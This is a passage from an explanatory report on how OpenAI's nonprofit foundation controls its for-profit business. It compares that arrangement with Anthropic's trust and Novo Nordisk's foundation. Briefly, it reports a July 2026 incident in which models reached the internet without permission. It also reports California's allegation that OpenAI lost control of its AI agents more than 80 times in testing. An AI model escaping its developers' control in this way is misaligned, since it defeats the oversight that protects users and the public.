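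The committee also has to know that the model exists. Kolter is entitled to all information regularly shared with the Group's board, along with anything else the board receives about safety. This right doesn't guarantee that Kolter will hear about an experiment if executives don't tell the board about it. The committee could ask, since its job is to review the company's practices, but part-time directors may not know which of the many experiments to ask about.

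If the committee's own powers fell short, the Foundation could still replace the Group's directors. That would be slower and more drastic than an order to switch off a model, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

### The nonprofit's right to research, technology and staff

OpenAI's researchers and models are in its business, OpenAI Group, so the Foundation has to get the support it needs from the Group. California's memorandum requires the Group to provide this support free of charge, including advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, programming interfaces and help from employees. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, and the Group can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

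These terms are generous for a shareholder with 26%. If the Foundation wanted ten researchers and an unreleased model for a year to study antibiotic resistance, and the Group said it needed them for its next product, the Foundation's board could insist, provided the request was reasonable and served the mission.

The Foundation has no research laboratory of its own, and its right of access to the Group's resources is limited. Any access to advanced research or intellectual property must preserve its commercial value, so the Foundation probably couldn't publish the Group's best training methods for other scientists to use. The memorandum's list of resources is open-ended but doesn't include computing by name. The right also doesn't require the Group to keep any researchers or computers separate from its product work.

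### Notice to the attorneys general

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to the Group's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either organisation's headquarters out of the state. The state attorney general's office can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed. Delaware also receives advance notice of significant changes in governance.

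Notice gives officials time to act but not a veto. If the Foundation agreed to sell control to Microsoft, for example, Bonta would have at least three weeks to study the deal and ask a court to stop it. He could also revisit the recapitalization if OpenAI's information turned out to be wrong, because his decision not to object depended on its accuracy.

A nonprofit board that kept all its powers but never used them would not have to give any such notice. California's terms provide for regular meetings to help officials follow the company's conduct between major changes. The directors on the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the Group must be available every quarter. The Group must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which the public can compare with the company's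 conduct.

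## How nonprofit control of OpenAI has worked in practice

OpenAI's nonprofit board has publicly used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. He returned five days later.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board's six members at the time were Altman, Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit managed the capped-profit company directly, four votes made a majority, and no investor could overrule or replace the directors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

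The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

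The employees could have carried out their threat to move to Microsoft. California won't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nobody can say how many signed the letter for that reason, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because the board wouldn't explain itself.

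The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they couldn't make employees work for his successor. If they had held out, they might have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any researchers, while those researchers built similar models at Microsoft, where no charity had any control. The board's mission was to make AGI benefit humanity, so this was a serious argument for giving way.

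Altman made some concessions: he and Brockman stayed off the board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which ran the investigation, concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Altman rejoined the board.

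If WilmerHale was right about the cause, the episode is better evidence of how dismissal works as a means of control than of a straightforward contest between safety and profit. Staff and a major investor together could make the board's legal power too damaging to use. The board might have won if it had given its reasons and had a successor whom the staff trusted. Merely delaying a product would not give 700 people a reason to leave.

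### What Musk v. Altman decided

Elon Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the nonprofit. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he said he was responding to deceptive conduct that the board had noticed when it fired Altman.

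One of Musk's claims was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when a donor gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. An ordinary donation leaves a charity much freer to decide how to pursue its mission. The court therefore had to consider whether Musk's early communications with Altman and Brockman had created a trust, as Goldman explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk accused Microsoft of helping with the alleged breach. He also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that Altman and Brockman had profited unfairly at the charity's expense. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

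Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after 2019, moving its employees and intellectual property into the business. The nonprofit's tax filings are consistent with work moving to the business. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, WTOP reported. But the nonprofit's board still managed the business after the move, so the drop in spending doesn't show that the nonprofit lost control.

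OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary, had wanted to control it, and was now trying to hurt a competitor of xAI, his own company. Sarah Eddy, one of the lawyers, argued that his donations came with no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

Toner and McCauley testified to the jury about Altman's 2023 dismissal. Discussing Musk's attempts to gain more power over OpenAI, Altman testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI. The same principle could apply to Altman, and after November 2023 it was reasonable to ask whether the board could still remove him.

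On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Musk had three years to sue, so the jury must have thought he knew enough to do so by 2021. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that this left the central questions of the case unanswered. The court did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had broken it.

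Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. The judge, Gonzalez Rogers, was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the jury returned. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff promised an appeal, but it is unconfirmed whether Musk has filed one. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

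The verdict doesn't bind the attorneys general, who weren't parties to the case. Their argument would also be simpler than Musk's. The San Francisco Foundation and other petitioners told Bonta that California law treats all of a charitable nonprofit's assets as held in trust for its purposes, whatever its donors said when giving. The state would still have to prove a breach, but it wouldn't need to show that Musk had attached conditions to his $38 million.

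### Board overlap and Christiano's appointment

When Bonta and Jennings approved the recapitalization, CalMatters's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported experts' concern that the business could end up "calling the shots" in numerous ways, partly because the two boards overlapped. Eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, and seven of eight did after the economist Larry Summers left in November 2025.

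In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the company. On September 9 it added Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and to its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

These appointments hardly changed the votes needed to overrule the business. If each director has one vote and replacing the Group's directors takes a majority of the Foundation's whole board, then Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, needed four of the seven shared directors to reach five votes when the board had eight members. With 11 members, Kolter and Christiano together still need four of the nine shared directors to reach six. They have more directors who could provide those four votes, but a majority still depends on people who would be voting to replace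 members of the Group's board, where they also sit.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the Group's board, like Kolter. This matters because if Christiano had taken a full seat on the Group's board, Kolter would have been the only director serving solely on the Foundation's.

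Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI evidently didn't choose a director who would simply reassure investors. In the announcement, the Foundation said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

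Christiano also kept a post as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The Foundation said that Christiano would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at the Center. This avoids a conflict in the government job but, as worded, doesn't stop Christiano from reviewing OpenAI's models as a director. OpenAI therefore gains an expert on model testing whom the government can no longer use for that work.

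### Whether the appointment met both states' terms

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's terms required the Foundation's board to have at least two directors who did not serve on the Group's board within a year of the recapitalization, and the chair of the Safety and Security Committee could be one of them. Kolter and Christiano fill those two seats, and OpenAI announced the second appointment seven weeks before the deadline of October 28, 2026.

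The California Attorney General's memorandum is worded differently. It required that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), in addition to the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. Read literally, "current" meant someone who already sat on the nonprofit's board when the parties signed the memorandum in October 2025. On that reading, one of the directors who served on both boards had to leave the Group's, and a new appointment such as Christiano, who wasn't a director in 2025, wouldn't satisfy the condition.

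On the other reading, "current" means serving as a director when the year ends, so Christiano qualifies and the two states' conditions have the same effect. Bonta and Jennings coordinated their reviews, so it is unlikely that they wanted different results and relied on a single word to record the difference. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics, accepts that the appointment met California's requirement, although it calls the appointment "the bare minimum".

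The literal reading of "current" would have separated the boards more, because moving one existing director would have reduced the number of shared directors from seven to six. OpenAI instead enlarged the Foundation's board, and the number of shared directors grew to nine. If Bonta contested this, the San Francisco court named in the memorandum would decide what "current" meant. The more generous reading would probably win, because it fits Delaware's terms and the purpose of the condition, which was to have a second director without duties to the business.

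### Directors' interests in OpenAI's partners

Most of the Group's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. In October 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in the newsletter Obsolete that three directors whom OpenAI called independent ran businesses that were its customers or stood to gain from its growth. Not For Private Gain raised a similar objection in September 2026 about the two directors who had joined in July. *OpenAI Report Card* added directors' interests revealed by documents in Musk's lawsuit.

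| Director of both boards | Interest that critics identify |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI; shares in the chip company Cerebras; a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra, an AI company that is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |
| Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras; runs a business with commercial ties to OpenAI |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Runs a business with commercial ties to OpenAI |
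| David Vélez | Runs a company that is an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs a company that is an OpenAI customer |

If none of these six counts as independent, only three of the nine shared directors do: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If only employment disqualifies a director, all nine except Altman are independent. The memorandum's test is stricter than that, but the board decides how strictly to apply it to its own members. Critics can therefore show more easily that the condition is weak than that OpenAI broke it.

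These interests also differ in kind. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. A director with shares in a supplier can gain if OpenAI overpays it. The chief executive of a bank that buys OpenAI's models has no obvious reason to want higher profits for OpenAI, because the bank would rather pay less. That executive may, however, want useful models sooner than a cautious safety committee would allow.

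The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is for the director to disclose it and leave the decision to others. Whether that happened matters more than the size of the director's shareholding. Altman reportedly has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. If the board follows this practice, it must often make important decisions without its chief executive. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish its standard for independence and the membership of its committees of independent directors, neither of which was public at the time.

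### Releases that the safety committee delayed

The best evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers came from Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He told the court that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of OpenAI, quoted the testimony from the trial transcript and rated OpenAI compliant with the condition that lets the committee require safety measures.

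The committee apparently used its authority in private and had the company accept the result, which the board could not do when it dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. A delay is a much smaller step than a dismissal, and probably more useful for safety, because the committee can impose delays repeatedly without putting the company at risk.

But Kolter didn't give enough detail for outsiders to judge how strict the committee is. A two-day delay to finish paperwork and a two-month delay to repair a dangerous model would both fit his description. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, so one or both formal requests may have come before the 2025 agreements. The lack of resistance could mean that the committee is powerful, or that it asked only for things the company was willing to do anyway.

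Much less is known about the committee's part in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation that followed. The company has not disclosed whether staff told the committee in May that models were reaching the internet without permission, or asked it about continuing the tests. If staff did neither, the committee had little chance to act, whatever its legal powers.

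Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but by early September it had no chief executive and no announced employees dedicated to overseeing the business. Part-time directors can read executives' reports, but checking them against a lab's internal records takes time and technical help. The Group must provide reasonable help free of charge, but someone at the Foundation has to request it.

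At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor answered that the business did the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that the chair had forgotten the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. That reading is harsh, since the question was about research staff. But the Foundation controls the business and its committee can halt a release, so "grantmaking organization" leaves out the more important part of its job.

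Another sign of weak oversight is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to specify safeguards before any model reached the highest level, "Critical". By September 2026 the published version was 17 months old, didn't mention the new corporate structure, and had no safeguards for the Critical level, although OpenAI was already treating its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks. The company had announced in August that it would update the rules. The committee responsible for safety practices could have insisted on an update earlier, but there is no public record that it tried.

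### How well OpenAI has kept the 2025 agreements

In its September review, Not For Private Gain assessed each of the 20 conditions in the two states' agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more. It judged one condition partly met, three potentially broken and one uncertain, and left two open because their deadlines had not passed. It did not say that OpenAI had definitely broken any condition.

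The eight presumptions cover matters such as whether OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general as promised and whether directors attend their annual training. They are less reassuring than they sound, because the reviewers had no evidence either way about whether OpenAI had done these things. Bonta's office can check, because it would know who came to its meetings and should have received the contract that sets out the committee's powers.

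The three potential breaches are also uncertain. Two concern whether the Group's directors are independent and whether the business has given the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The most serious concerns whether the Group's directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions. Not For Private Gain argues that the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on this. However, a company can make bad safety decisions out of carelessness, without anyone weighing shareholders' profits. Proving a breach would require meeting minutes, messages or testimony about why the directors decided as they did.

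The restructuring agreements contradict some criticisms of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* gives the company a bad mark for dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, also reports that it removed the word "safely". But the nonprofit's legal mission is in its certificate of incorporation, and California's memorandum left that mission unchanged and gave the business the same one. Delaware's announcement still describes the mission as including "safe development and distribution". Removing the word may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it didn't release the directors from their duties on safety.

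OpenAI has given few detailed replies. In May 2025, five months before the conditions existed, it wrote to Bonta's office that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations. In September, the Foundation described Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments to both states. The annual public report on the mission would be the natural place for a fuller answer, but OpenAI Group had not published one by early September. It is unclear whether it did so before the first year ended.

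### The Foundation's assets and grants

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year to more than 200 organisations, according to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. The grants came to about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets.

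The comparison is unfair to the Foundation for 2025. It started the year with only about $14 million, so $41 million was about three times what it had then. It didn't receive its large shareholding until the end of October, and it can't pay grants with shares in a private company unless the recipients want them or it finds a buyer.

The Foundation's spending in 2026 is a better test. In March, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, as part of a $25 billion commitment from the time of the recapitalization. By early December, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report based on the New York Times article.

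The Foundation has moved quickly for an organisation that made its first full-time hires in March, but it is still giving away a small part of its wealth. A private foundation must generally distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to meet its $25 billion commitment.

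Not For Private Gain argues that this is slow for a charity whose leaders think AGI is close. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have, by the end of the year, an internal system he would call AGI. If he is right, money for preparing society is worth far more now than in 2050. The Foundation could reply that giving away $8 billion a year with a new staff would waste much of it, and that shares it keeps may become more valuable. But it doesn't need the shares to stay in control, because its power to appoint directors comes from separate stock.

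The OpenAI Foundation lists three initial programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience (reducing AI's risks and spreading its benefits), and help for civil society. Lovely predicted in May 2025 that the nonprofit would spend most of its money buying OpenAI's services for charities and governments. The announced projects include public health data and AI forecasting for small farmers. They don't obviously fit that prediction, though a list of projects doesn't show which companies the recipients will pay.

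It can also be unclear whether an expense belongs to the Foundation or to OpenAI Group. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved money for the Group's shareholders, most of whom are not charities.

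OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% of their shares would put a much larger sum at stake. Not For Private Gain asked where OpenAI's 5% would come from. If the Group issued new shares to the government, every shareholder's stake would shrink in proportion, and the Foundation's original 26% would fall to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares itself, its stake would fall to 21%. At a company value of $500 billion, the second method would cost the Foundation $18.5 billion more than the first, which is more than 400 times its grants in 2025. OpenAI had not explained which method it had in mind. The choice would test the directors who sit on both boards, because the method that saved the Group's other shareholders money would cost the Foundation more.

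### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Most of the official investigations into OpenAI concern its products and security. In June, 42 state attorneys general were examining user safety, data practices and child protection at the company (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). Florida sued OpenAI and Altman that month, accusing them of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). After the Hugging Face incident, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents and privacy.

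Two inquiries concern governance more directly. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and that ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. But securities regulators protect investors, so they might require OpenAI to disclose a director's shares in Cerebras without asking whether the Cerebras contract served the charity.

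California has gone furthest. Attorney General Bonta's office began investigating the Hugging Face incident and later sued both OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

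In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced concessions that would ensure "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His office now alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that is true, the concessions didn't achieve their main purpose in their first year. But the lawsuit relies on California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so a court could rule for the state without deciding whether OpenAI violated the memorandum.

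The complaint names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the business it was supposed to restrain. That makes sense if the Foundation really controls the business, since a parent with the power to stop dangerous tests may share responsibility for not stopping them. But it also puts Bonta in an awkward position, because his office is responsible for protecting the Foundation's charitable assets, and any penalties against the Foundation would come out of those assets.

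## Other ways of owning a company with a public mission

OpenAI's record alone can't show whether nonprofit control changes how an AI company behaves, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under ordinary owners. Companies with other kinds of owners offer an imperfect comparison. Google has ordinary shareholders, Anthropic has a trust that picks most of its directors, and charitable foundations have controlled large businesses in Denmark for decades.

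### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Lévesque (2026), who teaches law at Queen's University, compared the three AI companies in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The companies have nearly the same stated missions but quite different legal forms. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Lévesque described each company's structure, examined its practices, and asked whether the structure affected them.

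Lévesque concludes that all three companies "ultimately move to the beat of the market", because AI is so expensive that they need to keep raising money. When the mission conflicts with financial interests, Lévesque writes, they put the financial interests first.

The transparency scores discussed earlier fit the modest claim that an unusual legal structure does not by itself make a company serve the public. OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled throughout, lost more than twice as many points as Google between 2024 and 2025. If legal form had a strong effect on openness, Google should probably have done worst.

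The stronger claim is that these companies always choose profit over their mission, and a single counterexample would refute it. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested the delay of a model, but this may not be a counterexample, because a delay can also protect profit by avoiding a scandal that would drive away customers. A proper test would have to find decisions where the safer choice was clearly less profitable and count how often each company made that choice, but companies are least likely to publish those decisions.

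Three cases are also too few to isolate the effect of ownership. Google differs from Anthropic in its age, its size and its advertising business, which can pay for AI research without new investors. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of Anthropic's trust or create the appearance of one. Comparing OpenAI before and after its two changes of structure since 2015 has a similar problem, because its need for money grew enormously over the same years.

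The three companies also compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. If that pressure is strong enough to make any company behave commercially, Lévesque would find similar conduct at all three, even if a trust or a nonprofit parent made a real difference in a calmer market. This limits what the comparison can show about legal forms in general. It is a weak defense of the companies, though, since they chose these structures to withstand such pressure.

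CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (January 2026) argued that combining for-profit incentives with nonprofit oversight is incoherent, and called Musk's lawsuit a critical test of such hybrids. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the test never took place.

### What shareholders could do for the mission

In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks before the full report, Lévesque (2026) expects share sales to weaken the incentive to put the mission first. But Lévesque also sees new opportunities for campaigners in shareholder activism and in the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies.

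Activist shareholders won't achieve much by voting at Anthropic, because its founders can outvote everyone else. Suing the directors looks more promising. Shareholders usually need a 2% stake to sue a PBC's directors, which would have cost $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before Anthropic's share sale. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, and a group of campaigners could plausibly own that much. They would still find it hard to win, because Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable.

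Securities law may help in a different way, by making false statements expensive. If a listed company exaggerates its safety precautions and the share price falls when the truth comes out, investors can sue. But the law protects investors from being misled, so it would give them no grounds to sue a company that openly told them it was cutting its safety budget.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation on the ordinary PBC. The trust holds one share with no right to any of the company's money, so a charity's assets are not at stake in the same way as at OpenAI. There is also no equivalent of the 2025 agreements that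 let two attorneys general follow what the OpenAI Foundation does.

The trust's power lies in appointing directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set out a plan for it to choose a growing part of the board and eventually a majority. It can now elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trust has five seats for trustees, who may have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic filed for its share sale in October 2026, four of the seats were filled:

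- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls relying on these five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

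Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both descriptions can be roughly right, because the trustees could act through the directors they chose. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask those directors to block the action, and replace any who refused.

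That is slower than a direct order. OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to leave such a decision to the board. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it appointed Liddell too.

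The trust has not always had its majority of four directors out of seven. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees hadn't replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for at least four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the management if the other three directors had voted together.

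### What the founders' share does

Anthropic has five classes of share, which it described in its filing. Lichtenberg (2026) explained how the classes work together in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
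| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

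Share class letters mean different things at different companies. Anthropic's Class N shares carry a financial interest but no votes, while OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation its control.

The founders' single Class F share keeps its 50.1% of the vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the seven founders decides how to use it. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four people can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes split in the same way as the public's. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake in the company, and according to Lichtenberg they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F vote.

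The trust and the founders together choose the whole board, so investors have almost no formal power over Anthropic, as the company intended. This protects the company equally from shareholders who want quicker profits and from those who think the founders have become reckless. Nasdaq's rules also treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of a Reuters article.

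The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their company for 90 days. Shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge from that point, so its real test may be many years away.

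### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts of this differ, partly because the rules have changed. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks self appointed mission guardians* summarises an academic paper which found that investors kept a way to override the trust's directors. The paper argues that this protects investors from serious harm but makes the directors less effective on safety, because they know investors can overrule them.

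Shortly before the share sale, loops could find no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any means of removing the trust against its will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If both that reading and the earlier account are right, the power to override has moved from investors to people who work at the company. This is better for the mission if staff care more about safety than investors do, as they may at Anthropic. But employees also own shares, so they have a financial interest too. OpenAI's staff could only threaten to resign when they opposed the nonprofit board in 2023, whereas Anthropic's staff would also have a vote.

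### Pressure that doesn't need votes

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply it with money and computers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model would have to consider the funding Anthropic might lose by missing a target, even though Google has no vote.

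*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies may have solved "for the wrong variable" by weakening their shareholders, because the greater threat to a private AI company's mission may come from groups other than shareholders. Microsoft influenced OpenAI during the 2023 crisis without having a seat on its board, which supports this argument.

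Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake that would be worth around $75 billion if the company were valued at $1.5 trillion. The fund holds Class N shares, which give it no control. At OpenAI, one nonprofit has both wealth and control, so its directors must decide how far to restrain the company whose success makes their charity rich. Anthropic's trustees don't face that conflict because their trust has control but no wealth. However, this also leaves them without money of their own if they need to hire experts.

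### How a foundation controls Novo Nordisk

The Danish company Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a useful comparison because its business depends on research. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, controls it through a wholly owned holding company, Novo Holdings. In November 2024, Novo Holdings held 28.05% of Novo Nordisk's capital and 77.28% of the votes, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

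The gap exists because the company has two classes of share. Novo Holdings' B shares, which the public can also buy, made up 3.98% of the capital and 1.26% of the votes. Its A shares, the rest of its holding, therefore made up 24.07% of the capital and 76.02% of the votes. For the same amount of capital, an A share carries about ten times as many votes as a B share. Other investors own 72% of the company but can't outvote the foundation even if they all agree.

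The Novo Nordisk Foundation's economic stake is close to the 26% that the OpenAI Foundation received, but its purpose is different. One of its two objectives is to provide a stable basis for the business and research of the Novo companies. The other is to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. A decision that makes Novo Nordisk stronger can serve both objectives. OpenAI's nonprofit has no duty to keep OpenAI in business, and OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing in some circumstances.

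### The replacement of Novo Nordisk's board

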